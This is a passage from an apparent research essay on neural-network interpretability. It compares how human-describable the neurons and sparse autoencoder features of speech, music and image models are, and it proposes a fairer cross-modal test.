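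The same kind of test would work for photographs if people marked the parts of a picture that matter. One could then compare how far the speech and image scores rise above chance. This comparison would show how well the explanations agree with people, but an explanation can agree with people without describing what the network does.

A similar limit applies to *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026), in which 20 people rated 600 written explanations of why a recording was fake. Overall, they gave better ratings to explanations that a model had written using saliency information. But they knew that every recording was fake, and they rated how well each explanation matched the sound. An explanation can match the sound without describing what the detector relied on. *Let Me Explain* (Weitz, 2021) examined spectrogram explanations presented by a virtual agent.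 It followed an earlier finding that such an agent increased users' trust in a speech recogniser, but trust can rise even if users don't understand the spectrogram any better.

### Counting the neurons that people can describe

One could compare how speech and image networks are organised by counting the neurons or sparse autoencoder features that people can describe. Reid labelled 40 of 50 neurons in Whisper tiny, but that number depends on what one listener was willing to name, so it would not be comparable with the share from an image study that used different judges and a different standard.

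*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* uses an explicit standard. The researchers trained two small networks, one to recognise five genres of music and the other to recognise five instruments. They gave each recording at most one tag for each of eight acoustic measurements. For example, a recording is "bright" if the centre of its spectrum is in the highest quarter of the training data and "dark" if it is in the lowest. A recording in between gets neither tag. For each of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, a program searched for a combination of tags, such as "soft and melodic", that fitted the recordings that activated the neuron strongly but not those that activated it weakly.

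The researchers then tested each description on other recordings. They accepted a description if at least half of the recordings that fitted it activated the neuron to at least 60% of its maximum. A neuron that is strongly active for nearly everything would pass this test with any description, so they also checked whether the neuron was more active for recordings that fitted the description than for the rest. Several neurons had meaningful descriptions, and most of the accepted descriptions passed the second check.

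This result cannot be compared with Reid's. The genre network was trained on part of about four hours of music, a tiny fraction of Whisper's training data. Both music networks also took a list of 57 acoustic measurements as input rather than sound. These included the eight that the tags are based on, so the networks' neurons should be easier to describe in those terms than neurons in a network that takes a spectrogram as input.

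Differences in vocabulary also make comparisons with image networks difficult. Network Dissection compares neurons with a set of labelled visual concepts, while CLIP-Dissect uses a model of pictures and text to choose descriptions from an open vocabulary. A method with more descriptions to choose from will find an acceptable one for more neurons. Image networks could therefore score higher than the music networks even if their neurons were no more specific.

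The share of a network's features that people can name depends on whether they can read the data, as well as on the network itself. The network with scrambled pixels has hidden layers identical to those of the ordinary network, but if we asked people to name its features by looking at the pictures that activate them, they would name almost none.

Measures that do not rely on naming avoid this problem. Aparin and colleagues, for example, had to remove far more features to erase a spoken vowel than researchers sometimes need to remove to erase a concept in text models. This might mean speech models spread information more widely, but the models, autoencoders and erased concepts all differed, and the comparison does not include images.

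A fairer test would compare photographs and speech within one model that accepts both, using the layers that process both. Researchers would train separate sparse autoencoders on the activations for each kind of input, keeping the size and the number of active features the same. They could then write a description of each feature and have people use it to predict which of two new inputs activates the feature more, rather than asking them whether the feature makes sense. Descriptions of speech features could refer to phonemes, so that researchers could check the predictions against existing labels without anyone having to listen to the speech. They would still need to account for the amount of training data, because a model trained on far more photographs than speech might have photograph features that are easier to interpret for that reason alone.
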